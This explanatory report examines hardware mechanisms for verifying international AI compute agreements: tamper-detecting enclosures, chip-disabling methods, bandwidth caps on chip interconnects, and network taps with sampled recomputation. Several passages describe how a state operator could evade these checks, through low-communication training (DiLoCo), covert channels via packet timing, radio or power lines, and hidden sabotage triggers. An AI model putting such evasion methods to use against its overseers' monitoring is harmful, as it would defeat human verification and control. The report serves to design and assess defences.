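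They also describe a sealed data center in a shipping container, meant for armed forces that need to hide where their computers are. Both sides would inspect the container at a joint facility, and its owner could then move it anywhere. It would keep sending signed records through the owner's network, which would hide its location. If the records stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

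The container's sensors could still give its location away. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out how far away the container was from when the sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would help. Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative, and armed forces would probably be among the last to accept it.

The building itself can also serve as the enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, proposes extending attestation to an entire data center and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains that proposals based on network taps also rely on guards and inspections of the building. Using the building as the enclosure is the easiest option to introduce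 because nobody has to modify a server. However, the Prover's technicians would work inside the boundary every day, and Harack and colleagues warn that a single altered device might expose the data of everything around it.

### Repairs and spare accelerators

How often technicians need to open an enclosure depends on how many accelerators it contains. If each accelerator independently has a probability p of failing within a year, the chance that none of n accelerators fails that year is (1 − p)ⁿ.

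Public figures for p are scarce. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. The training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. That makes at most 363 hardware faults, or about 15 per 100 accelerators per year.

The yearly repair rate is probably below 15 percent, because a restart clears some faults and others may have been in equipment outside the servers. If about 60 percent of the faults required someone to open a server, the rate would be 9 percent. Both rates come from H100s, and the newer liquid-cooled racks may need repairs more or less often.

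| Accelerators in one enclosure | Chance of no failure in a year, at 9% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85% |
| 4 (GB200 tray) | 69% | 52% |
| 8 (H100 server) | 47% | 27% |
| 72 (GB200 rack) | 0.1% | 0.0008% |

A sealed rack of 72 accelerators will almost certainly contain a failed one within a year. The operator could leave it there and rely on spares, much as solid-state drives set aside extra memory to replace worn-out cells. At an annual failure rate of 9 percent, a rack loses 6 or 7 accelerators a year on average. If the operator planned to use only 60 and kept 12 as spares, the chance that at least 60 still worked at the end of the year would be about 99 percent. At a 15 percent failure rate, the same confidence would require 18 spares.

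Those spares make up 17 to 25 percent of the rack, an overhead that developers would probably accept only with top-level support. But if the software can use every accelerator that still works, including the spares, the average loss over the first year is only about 5 to 8 percent.

Small enclosures use spares less efficiently. At a 9 percent annual failure rate, a server with eight accelerators would need to keep two as spares, or 25 percent of its capacity, for a 97 percent chance of having six still working at the end of the year. The effect of a failure also depends on the network layout. In an NVL72, switches connect every accelerator to every other, so the rest can keep working when one fails. Google arranges its TPUs in a grid where data passes from one chip to the next, so a failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

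Spares can't replace a broken pump or a leaking pipe, and they eventually run out. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators stay in use for around three years, in which time a rack would lose about 18 of them at the lower failure rate and 28 at the higher one. Most operators would want to open the rack before the three years are up.

Each opening of the enclosure gives the Prover a chance to disguise tampering as maintenance. Harack and colleagues propose having an inspector watch all work on the chips, though they don't know how much this would slow operations. A data center with 10,000 accelerators would have 900 to 1,500 failures a year, or roughly two to four a day, so inspectors would have to be on site almost constantly.

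Sealed trays could avoid this problem. A technician could pull out the faulty tray without opening it, put in a sealed replacement and send the old one to a joint facility, where both sides would watch the repair. Each failure would take four accelerators out of service instead of one. If each tray came back after two weeks, about 140 to 230 of the 10,000 accelerators (1.4 to 2.3 percent) would be away at any time. Developers might tolerate that loss even in ordinary circumstances. The tray therefore looks like the best compromise of the five sizes, at least for racks that encrypt their NVLink traffic.

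### Disabling the chip

A record of tampering is not enough against a state that has openly left the agreement, so the enclosure would also need a way to disable the accelerator.

Capacitors are the most practical method for existing chips. They would charge during normal operation, and the tamper sensors would release the charge into the chip at a voltage high enough to damage its circuits. Petrie and Aarne think this would need only fairly simple extra circuitry and no change to the die, but they don't report testing it on an accelerator. Capacitors slowly lose their charge, so chips in storage or transit would need a battery as well.

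Antifuses could do the same job from within the die. An antifuse is a tiny switch that starts open and closes permanently when it receives a high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip and make the chip work only while they are in a particular pattern. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would close many of them at once, disabling the chip. An attacker would find this damage very hard to undo, but nobody can add antifuses to a finished die.

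A third method puts a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive material that burns at very high temperature, on the chip. A small electrical pulse would ignite the layer and destroy the chip. O'Gara and colleagues also list acid and materials that expand and crack the silicon. All of these methods are experimental, and manufacturers would have to show that the materials remain stable for years next to a hot chip.

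In a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a hardware engineer described testing a cruder version on real GPUs, using small commercial explosives on NVIDIA's P100, a much older data center chip. The engineer called the method reliable, but only four of the eight trials clearly destroyed the chip. One knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The trials also didn't connect the explosives to a tamper sensor. Few data centers would accept explosives anyway, and the engineer acknowledged that they would require permits, trained staff and a container to hold the blast.

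A less destructive option is to erase data the chip needs to run. O'Gara and colleagues mention the key the chip uses to start up and the calibration settings for its connections to other components. Erasing these wouldn't endanger staff, and the manufacturer could restore the chip after a false alarm. But a state might learn to restore it too.

### False alarms and sabotage

Permanent disablement makes false alarms much more expensive, because each one destroys everything inside the enclosure. Larger enclosures don't reduce the loss if each has the same false alarm rate as a smaller one. At one false alarm per enclosure every ten years, an operator with 10,000 accelerators in sealed racks of 72 would have about 14 false alarms a year, which would destroy about 1,000 accelerators. The operator would lose the same number if each accelerator had its own enclosure.

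To limit the loss to 0.1 percent of accelerators a year, an enclosure could average only one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 enclosures running for a year without a false alarm. For comparison, Staat and colleagues tested their radio system in a working server for 10 days.

Tamper sensors are also hard to use in AI servers. Petrie and Aarne would monitor for rapid temperature changes, but an accelerator's temperature also changes quickly when a large job starts or a cooling pump fails. They recommend letting each sensor trigger the response independently, so each one adds its own false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attacker would then need to disable only one of the two.

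False alarms may also be correlated. An earthquake or a cooling failure could set off thousands of enclosures at once, and an enemy could try to cause this deliberately. Cutting off a building's cooling water would normally stop its accelerators for a few days, but if the sudden heat set off the enclosures, they would destroy the accelerators.

The state that helped design the enclosure could also build in a hidden trigger. Petrie and Aarne warn of sabotage that starts on a signal or a timer, and of subtle errors that slow a rival's research, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iran's nuclear program. O'Gara and colleagues add that an agency with the power to restrict chips becomes a target even if it never abuses that power, because an attacker who breaks into its systems could disrupt legitimate work.

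A sensible precaution is to have the disabling circuit respond only to sensors inside its own enclosure, with no connection to the network. Someone who stole the keys for updating the rules could then not destroy the chips remotely. The circuit could still contain a hidden timer, so both sides would need to examine it and take random samples apart.

States accept locks on some of their most important equipment. Harack and colleagues point to the permissive action links on many nuclear weapons, which prevent unauthorized people from using them. But a state controls its own links, whereas a treaty enclosure would put a partly foreign device next to its most valuable computers. States would probably agree much more readily to a tamper-evident enclosure than to one that can lock the computers.

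As a middle course, the enclosure could cut the power and keep it off until an inspector comes. A false alarm would then mean losing days of work instead of the hardware. A state that had left the treaty could reconnect the power itself, but doing this for thousands of trays would take time.

### Enclosures for AI hardware in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a complete tamper-detecting enclosure around a modern AI accelerator. TamperSec may be the closest to having such an enclosure. In a job notice posted by jonathan h, the company says it develops secure enclosures for AI hardware that prevent even nanometer-scale changes to the chips. It is seeking engineers to design sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests that the enclosures use a mesh. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites TamperSec's website, but the company doesn't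 seem to have released test results to support its claim.

Important evidence is missing for each of the other candidates. The advertising for the ENFORCER SRX1 doesn't show that the server could cool a tray of B200s. No one has yet shown that the radio system works in an AI server with liquid flowing through the enclosure.

Demand for sealed enclosures may come first from companies that want to protect their own models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded rack enclosures around systems that process the most sensitive models, and for accelerators that protect those models even under physical attack. The shielding is meant to keep radio signals from leaking out and would not by itself detect an intruder. But a company that already encloses its racks has solved part of the cooling problem and has the kind of closed metal case that the radio system needs.

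Petrie and Aarne likewise expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially to protect model weights, which is one reason they put tamper evidence first in their plan. They think a basic version for existing data centers could be ready within one to three years. The work would start with a study of how often AI servers need maintenance and how much operators could reduce that need. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers could start testing the protection itself on FPGAs if the chip designers don't cooperate.

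## Limiting the links between chips to cap the size of a cluster

A large training run needs thousands of accelerators that exchange data constantly, while a model that answers users can run on a much smaller group. An agreement that bans large training runs but allows inference could therefore let accelerators communicate quickly within small groups but only slowly between them. Enforcing this cap does not require reading the data or accessing the inside of a chip, so it could probably be in place long before sealed enclosures for accelerators.

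A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so training and inference both split it across a group of chips that need fast links to each other. Training also requires the groups to communicate. Each group usually holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to compute gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter. At every step, the groups have to average their gradients before they continue. In inference, each group answers requests without needing anything from the other groups.

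### The fixed set

The idea of limiting links between chips comes from export policy. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked for ways to build advanced chips that buyers could not combine to train large models. Its example was a product containing up to 256 accelerators, with fast links between them but a limit of 1 GB/s on data going in or out of the product. The devices would recognize one another by cryptographic signatures, with the keys stored in tamperproof hardware. The government could exempt such products from its export controls.

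Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND took up the idea in 2024 and used the term "fixed set" for a small number of tightly linked chips that the owner can't easily link to any others. *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), another reply to the request, suggested that a chip could require remote approval if it detected that it was part of a large or fast cluster. No exemption of this kind appears to have followed.

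The limit in the 2023 example is far below the 12,800 GB/s that 256 H100s can normally send, at 50 GB/s per network card. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the fixed set to treaties, with the aim of making large training runs about 100 times slower. A three-month run would then take about 25 years.

### How long a synchronization takes

Suppose a model has 10¹² parameters and each gradient takes up two bytes, so a full set of gradients is 2 TB. In the usual method of averaging, each group sends about 2 TB while the groups add up their gradients and another 2 TB while they distribute the totals. It receives the same amount at the same time. The time this takes depends on the speed of the group's outside connection:

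| Speed in each direction | Equivalent to | Time to send 4 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 7,200 GB/s | All 72 network cards in a GB300 rack | 0.6 seconds |
| 100 GB/s | One of those cards | 40 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | The limit in the 2023 example | 67 minutes |
| 125 MB/s | A 1-gigabit cable | 9 hours |
| 1 MB/s | A slow home connection | 46 days |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, take 10 seconds as a reasonable length for one training step. An unrestricted rack can easily synchronize within that time while it computes. At 100 GB/s, the chips would spend most of their time waiting, and training would take about four times as long, rising to about 400 times as long at 1 GB/s.

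Inference needs far less bandwidth than training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that each accelerator processes 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second at two bytes per token, so a group of 72 needs 1.4 MB/s. For training a model with 671 billion parameters, they estimate 260 GB/s per group, more than 100,000 times as much. A cap could therefore be far below what ordinary training needs and still leave ample room for inference.

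US rules have used link speed before. A 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari noted in April 2026 that there was no quantitative analysis of where to set a cap on links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimates begin to fill that gap.

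### Imposing a cap on installed hardware

Software is the fastest way to impose a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could set up a monitor and a limiter in a couple of person-weeks. However, the software would run on the Prover's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version trivially spoofable.

A limit in the network card's firmware would be harder to remove, because many cards accept only code that their maker has signed. Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components around an accelerator, so a firmware change can sometimes be made without the chip designer's help. But NVIDIA makes many of the network cards used with its own chips. An owner could also replace a limited card with an ordinary one, so inspectors would still have to check the hardware.

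It may be simpler to remove the fast hardware. Operators could take out the cables and switches that join the groups and leave each group with one slow connection. A 1-gigabit card can't carry more than 125 MB/s, whatever software the Prover installs. This approach would work for old and new chips without the manufacturer's cooperation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests audits, cameras, cable inspections and tamper-resistant enclosures to prevent operators from reconnecting the chips later.

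A GB200 or GB300 rack is already a natural group, but older servers would need some rewiring. An H100 server has 640 GB of HBM, and a model with 10¹² parameters takes up at least 1 TB at one byte per parameter, so serving it requires a group of two or more servers. Operators would have to keep a fast local switch in each group and cut only the links beyond it.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes installing a traffic shaper, a device that limits the data rate, on the connection out of each rack. The Verifier and the Prover could each make one and install the two in series. Data can't pass faster than the slower device allows, so neither side has to trust the other's device to enforce the cap. The shapers only measure volume, so the data can stay encrypted. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo has prototyped a similar limit for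 single server trays, using programmable network cards.

A flexHEG interlock could impose the cap with encryption keys, by decrypting only data from approved partners. O'Gara and colleagues, including Gabriel Kulp, who led the RAND work, also suggest using encrypted links to limit how many accelerators can work together. The parties could then change the size of the groups without changing the cables. But the interlock would have to encrypt data at full network speed within each group, while a traffic shaper only has to handle the slow connection.

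Like an interlock, a cap has to cover every route data could take out of the group of chips. Lucid Computing would inspect the machines for undeclared network parts, particularly wireless ones.

A state that openly left the agreement could undo most of these measures. A data center with 100,000 accelerators has roughly one network cable per accelerator. If 100 technicians each reconnected 100 cables a day, they would finish in ten days.

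### A test on four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers to test a cap, each with two A100s (the generation before the H100) and joined by 100-gigabit Ethernet. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s when they trained two small language models across both, and about 10 KB/s when they ran inference on a 70-billion-parameter model.

The tests also covered other kinds of inference, in case images or video needed much more bandwidth. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB/s, with peaks of about 700 KB/s at one request every two seconds. Video generation caused less traffic because the chips spent longer computing each result.

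These results support the basic idea, but the test was much easier than monitoring a real data center would be. The language model used for inference fitted on one server, whereas companies often spread a model over many. The monitor also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a Prover could send data between readings. A second alarm, triggered by more than 2 GB in an hour, would catch large transfers. A hard limit on link speed would avoid the timing problem because it always applies.

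### Synchronizing every few hundred steps

A Prover can avoid most of this traffic by synchronizing less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced one way to do this, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps. The groups then average their changes and continue from the result.

In the example above, 500 steps of 10 seconds take 83 minutes. At 1 GB/s, each synchronization adds 67 minutes, so training takes 1.8 times as long as without a cap, instead of 400 times. A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo uses four bits per number instead of 16, which reduces the transfer from 4 TB to 1 TB and the time to send it to 17 minutes. The chips keep computing during the transfer, which would finish long before the next one was due, so the cap would hardly slow training.

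Making this kind of training 100 times slower would require a cap of about 2 MB/s, barely more than the 1.4 MB/s that a group needs for text inference. The 100,000-fold gap between training and inference therefore nearly disappears, at least for models small enough that each group can hold a full training copy.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested DiLoCo, synchronizing once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but their alarm still caught the run because each synchronization caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s. However, a Prover that knew about the alarm could spread the data out over time. With a hard limit of 1 MB/s, sending 100 GB would take 28 hours. The ordinary training run, which moved 10 TB at about 2 GB/s, would have taken roughly 80 minutes. The limit would therefore make the DiLoCo run about 20 times slower than the ordinary one, though compressing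 the data would reduce the slowdown.

#### The largest runs

Lucid Computing puts the largest public DiLoCo-style runs at about 10 billion parameters, citing INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on computers on three continents. Prime Intellect reported about 400 times less synchronization traffic than in ordinary training. The chips ran at 36 to 41 percent of their maximum speed, slightly below the 38 to 43 percent Meta achieved when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in the ordinary way.

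The 10-billion figure is out of date. Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, was trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using a descendant of DiLoCo. Training took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, about half the 10²⁴ threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty and about a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3.

Training in separate groups can produce a worse model even when the chips stay busy. The groups' copies of the model drift apart between synchronizations, and their average may have learned less than a single model trained on the same data. This loss tends to grow with the number of groups, although it shrank as the models got larger in Google's 2025 tests. A run on 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72 would have about 1,400 groups, far more than these public runs have joined. Nobody has shown that DiLoCo works at that scale, but relying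 on a cap in a treaty would mean assuming that it won't.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that fixed sets offer modest benefits in the near term but will probably become less valuable as distributed training improves.

### Groups too small to hold the model

Lucid Computing tries to solve this problem by limiting memory as well as bandwidth. DiLoCo needs a full training copy of the model in each group, and training takes more memory than inference. Lucid's example is a GB200 rack with 13.5 TB of HBM, which can serve a model with 6 trillion parameters at one byte each. Training takes 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, so training a model ten times larger would take 480 to 960 TB. One copy would fill 36 to 71 racks, so the slow links would have to carry data at every step instead of once every few hundred steps.

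The Prover could instead put different layers of the model in different racks and pass results between them. To prevent this, Lucid would add a router that sends every request to a randomly chosen rack. With 100 racks, a result would have a 1 percent chance of reaching the rack it was meant for. Lucid estimates that with a limit of 1 gigabit per second per rack, training the larger model would take at least 350 times as long.

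This estimate warrants caution because Lucid had Anthropic's Claude produce the underlying analysis, and the design was still unbuilt when Lucid published it. According to the analysis, the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold if the operator could choose which racks share a router. The operator could then put the same layers in all of those racks, so any of them would have the layers needed. To prevent this, Lucid would have auditors assign the racks at random and reshuffle them regularly.

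The design also offers little protection against models that fit in one rack's memory. A GB200 rack has enough HBM to train a model with 10¹² parameters at 8 bytes each. With DiLoCo, every rack could send a computer outside the group 0.5 TB of parameter changes, at four bits each, and get back an average of the same size. At 1 gigabit per second this takes 67 minutes in each direction, less than the 83 minutes of computing between synchronizations. Random routing would be only a minor obstacle, because every rack needs the same average. Lucid's claim that its cap and router would still keep racks from efficiently training such a model together looks too optimistic.

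### The A800 and H800

US export rules have already provided a test of slower links. Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a license for China only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and link speed. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that kept nearly all the computing speed that matters for AI but had slower NVLink. Both had 400 GB/s, down from 600 GB/s on the A100 and 900 GB/s on the H100.

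On paper, the H800's slower links should have slowed training. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) modeled the training of GPT-3 on 16,384 H100s in groups of 256 and estimated that raising NVLink bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 2 TB/s would cut training time by 37 percent. The H800's bandwidth is lower than the H100's by about the same factor as that increase.

DeepSeek nevertheless used H800s to train V3, one of the best open models of its time. Its technical report describes how its engineers worked around the slow links. They avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across chips and depends heavily on NVLink. They designed the model to send each token to experts on at most four servers. They also scheduled the work so that chips could compute and communicate at the same time, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (15 percent) for communication. Some of those units would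 probably have been needed for communication on an H100 too.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It replaced the old test with limits on a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. The new limits covered both the A800 and the H800, and slower links alone were no longer enough to get around the rules.

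The H800 is only weak evidence against a fixed set, because NVIDIA slowed the links inside the server by about half and left the network between servers unchanged. A fixed set would leave the inside links unchanged and slow the outside network, by a factor of thousands in the 2023 example. DeepSeek's scheduling could not have hidden a delay of 67 minutes at every step. But DeepSeek's engineers redesigned both the model and the software around the slow links, and a Prover under a cap would do the same. Estimates of how much a cap slows training will therefore tend to be too high if they assume today's training methods.

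### What a cap would do to permitted work

Companies often serve a large model from many accelerators, even when fewer would have enough memory, because it is more efficient. DeepSeek's report describes spreading V3 over 320 chips to generate text. A cap of one eight-chip server per group would make this arrangement impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a large model may run very slowly without fast links. Allowing larger groups would solve both problems, but those groups could also train larger models. As companies introduce bigger models, they will want the parties to raise the limit.

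Limiting the links also slows the loading of a model. A terabyte of weights takes 2.2 hours to load at 125 MB/s and nearly 12 days at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts above the limit or loading the weights from a server that the Verifier trusts. Loading moves data in only one direction, which helps to distinguish it from training.

Some kinds of inference also need more bandwidth than text does. A rack handling mostly images could receive 30 to 60 MB/s, according to the analysis behind Lucid's design. A cap of 2 MB/s, low enough to hinder DiLoCo, would prevent such a rack from running at full speed.

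Lucid's random router would have further drawbacks. Each message in a conversation could go to a different rack, so the user's software would have to resend the whole conversation every time. Web searches and other tools would have to run outside the rack. Lucid Computing expects modest changes for companies that only serve models, but much more disruption for researchers who debug code on the machines or fine-tune models. Scientists who use accelerators for work such as weather simulation may also need fast links, and the parties would have to decide whether to set aside separately inspected clusters for them.

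Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, is the hardest case. The chips that generate attempts send out only text, which fits under almost any cap, but they periodically need new weights from the chips that train the model. At one byte per parameter, an update for a model with 10¹² parameters takes 2.2 hours at 125 MB/s. Developers could reduce the delay by training only a small set of added weights. If these made up 1 percent of the model and took two bytes each, an update would take less than three minutes.

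So a cap would slow reinforcement learning that an agreement permits, and often wouldn't stop it if the agreement bans it. Failing to stop it is a serious weakness, because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of the improvement in their models. A cap is better suited to an agreement that only restricts training new, larger models from scratch.

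## Copying network traffic and recomputing samples of it

A cap on the links between chips limits how much data leaves a group, but gives the Verifier no evidence of what the chips computed. A network tap could supply some evidence by copying the traffic on a cable, so that another computer can later repeat part of the work and compare the results. For example, if a data center reports that a model wrote a particular reply, the second computer runs the same model on the same prompt and should get the same reply.

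Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a full system of this kind in the working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The system is meant for rival states that don't trust each other's chips or any seal.

### One prompt, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user sends a prompt to a pod of a few hundred accelerators. The pod's only outside connection is its front-end link, which also carries file transfers and the operator's commands. The tap on this link treats all the traffic alike:

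1. It computes a hash for each group of data packets, without working out which packets belong to the prompt.
2. It sends the hashes toward the Verifier over an optical fiber. On the way, a relay belonging to the Prover turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light, which removes any message hidden in the light's brightness or timing.
3. Glass splitters copy the signal for both sides. The Prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else, and the Verifier's device confirms that the relay changed nothing.
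4. The Prover stores the original traffic, along with a manifest that states which hashes belong to which prompt, reply or file.

The Verifier can't read the traffic from the hashes, but the Prover can no longer change the traffic without creating a mismatch. Weeks later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, perhaps including those for this prompt. The evaluation takes place inside the Prover's building, on computers with no connection to any other network:

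1. The Verifier sends in its chosen hashes through a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction.
2. The Prover supplies the matching traffic and states which model, software and settings it used.
3. At least three separate sets of computers check the traffic against the hashes and recompute the reply. The Prover trusts one set, the Verifier another and a third party the last.
4. Each set checks the work against the agreed rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
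5. The computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they all agree.

A Prover that can't produce matching traffic has failed the check. If the recomputed reply is different, or the verdicts disagree, the parties investigate.

Any chip fast enough to run a large model is too complex for the Verifier to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore proposes that a small, simple device manage an ordinary accelerator. The device gives the accelerator the prompt but withholds the reply the Prover claims to have produced, so a rigged accelerator can't return the expected answer by copying it.

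### Why the tap does so little

The tap handles all of the pod's confidential traffic at full speed. If it were programmable, an attacker might reprogram it to leak secrets, so Cankaya would build it from fixed circuits that can do little more than hash. Judging whether a reply helped someone commit fraud takes complicated software, possibly another AI model. That software can run in the evaluation room, where it processes only a small sample and doesn't delay replies to customers.

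The delay also lets the Verifier examine old records with software that didn't exist when the Prover made them, so the Prover can't be sure that a disguise that works today will keep working. However, the Prover has to store the traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly.

### Guards instead of trusted chips

Cankaya advises against trying to build a complex chip that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Such sabotage adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

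In this system, the two sides only have to agree on parts that contain no logic, such as splitters, diodes and cables. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. Guards and cameras monitor who enters the building and what they touch, and inspectors take randomly chosen parts to a laboratory. Tamper-evident seals can help, but the system doesn't depend on them.

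If a Prover switched off a tap, the hashes would stop and the Verifier would notice. To cheat undetected, the Prover would have to rewire the cables, or take over the Verifier's tap and make it produce hashes that pass later checks. This is a strong defense against a covert adversary, but it would not stop a state that openly expels the guards. It also requires the Prover to admit people who might be spies. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

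### How many records to check

If the Verifier checks a random fraction f of all records and k of the records are false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. With 10,800 checks a day, f is about one in 1.6 million:

| False records per day | Share of all requests | Chance of detection in one day | In 30 days |
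|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00006% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.0006% | 6% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000,000 | 0.03% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, not on fleet size. About 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching a Prover that falsifies 0.1 percent of its records, whether it has a thousand GPUs or a million. Recomputing the samples also takes little compute at this scale. Each GPU in the example answers about 85,000 requests a day, so one GPU could repeat 10,800 of them in about three hours at the same efficiency. Replaying them one at a time would take longer, but the workload is small enough to allow it.

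Sampling is good at detecting large violations but bad at detecting small ones. If the rule forbids helping anyone design a weapon, even 100 forbidden replies a day may be too many, but the chance that sampling finds any of them that day is only 0.006 percent.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record and never rejects an honest one. If one honest record in 10,000 failed because of a hardware or software fault, the Verifier would get about one false alarm a day. A Prover could then dismiss real evidence of cheating as another fault. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

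### Which cables can carry a tap

The traffic between a data center and the outside world is small. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya uses DeepSeek's published figures to estimate that a unit of 256 H100-generation GPUs produces about 385,000 tokens per second. With the usual packaging, each token takes up about 250 bytes on the network, so the unit sends about 0.77 gigabits per second. At that rate, a data center with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second.

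Cankaya estimates that even if the real traffic were 100 times larger, the tap hardware would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the cost of a data center like xAI's Colossus 1. The German stock exchange, for example, already records its trading network with 60 similar commercial devices.

The networks inside the data center are harder to tap:

| Network | Traffic per 256 GPUs | What a tap could do | Cost, as share of data center |
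|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end | Under 1 Gb/s | Hash everything | About 0.01% |
| Storage | About 3 Tb/s | Hash everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Scale-out | About 205 Tb/s | Hash random samples | 0.2–1.5% |
| NVLink (copper) | Higher still | Nothing without the manufacturer's help | Unknown |

For the scale-out network, Cankaya would put a splitter on every optical cable and connect the splitters to a switch that randomly picks one cable at a time. The Prover wouldn't know which cable the switch had picked. A single captured set of gradients is practically unique, so the Verifier could check it against the declared training run.

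However, a splitter weakens the signal. Diverting 10 percent of the light reduces the main link's signal by about 0.5 decibels (a logarithmic measure of signal loss), and the splitter and its joints can add another 0.3 decibels of loss. Links between pods can usually tolerate this. Within pods, many operators use a cheaper type of fiber, which can support a tap only if the cables run directly between machines and the tap takes just 5 percent of the light. Measurements from Meta's data centers suggest that some links have much less signal to spare than others, and Cankaya expects that a loss of even half a decibel would noticeably raise the failure rate across a fleet. Diverting less light protects the main link, but the tap's signal may then need amplifying.

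Google's TPU pods are a particular problem because they can contain more than 9,000 chips, enough for an entire frontier training run, and they send light in both directions through the same fiber, which makes splitting difficult. Copper links can't be split passively, so a tap would have to read the signal electronically and send it on, or the maker of the network switches would have to build in a copying function. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

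Encryption is less of an obstacle for most current systems, because the operator usually holds the keys and can give them to the evaluation room later. But in a TEE the operator never has the keys, so the rack-wide protection on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin could make tapped traffic unreadable. The parties might then have to choose between attestations and taps on those links.

### Results that differ slightly between runs

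A recomputed reply may differ from the original even if the Prover was honest. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in an accelerator depends on the chip, the software, how the model is split across chips and how many requests the chip processes together. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Comparing hashes makes this worse, because a single changed bit produces a completely different hash.

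One remedy is to record everything that affects the order of the additions. According to Cankaya's overview, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the Prover could log that number and declare the other settings once. The evaluation computer could then repeat the additions in the original order, even on a different kind of chip. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with software not yet optimized for speed.

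A method called DiFR instead accepts small differences and tests whether the declared model is likely to have produced the reply. This is faster, but any tolerance gives the Prover some freedom to hide messages in its choice of words. Exact replay seems worth the extra effort when the Prover is a state.

The packets can also vary, since operating systems don't always divide the same data into packets the same way. The Prover would have to store the packets or install networking software that always divides data identically.

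### Computing that never crosses a tapped cable

Recomputation checks only the work that leaves a record. A Prover could smuggle a secret job into the pod inside an innocent-looking file, run it on idle accelerators and smuggle the results out through packet timing, unused header fields, radio signals or the power lines.

Cankaya proposes that the front-end tap rewrite headers and adjust timing to remove hidden messages. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that does this with a programmable switch, but nobody has made a version from fixed circuits. To limit hidden communication over radio and power lines, Cankaya suggests jammers, shielding and filters, and aims to keep it below a few kilobits per second rather than eliminate it.

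Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second could still get through the front-end tap. At that speed, sending out a terabyte of secretly trained weights would take about 2,500 years. But the same channel could carry about 540,000 tokens of text a day, at two bytes per token, which is enough to get useful answers from a secret research project. Taps therefore look much better at preventing the theft or export of a model than at preventing its secret use.

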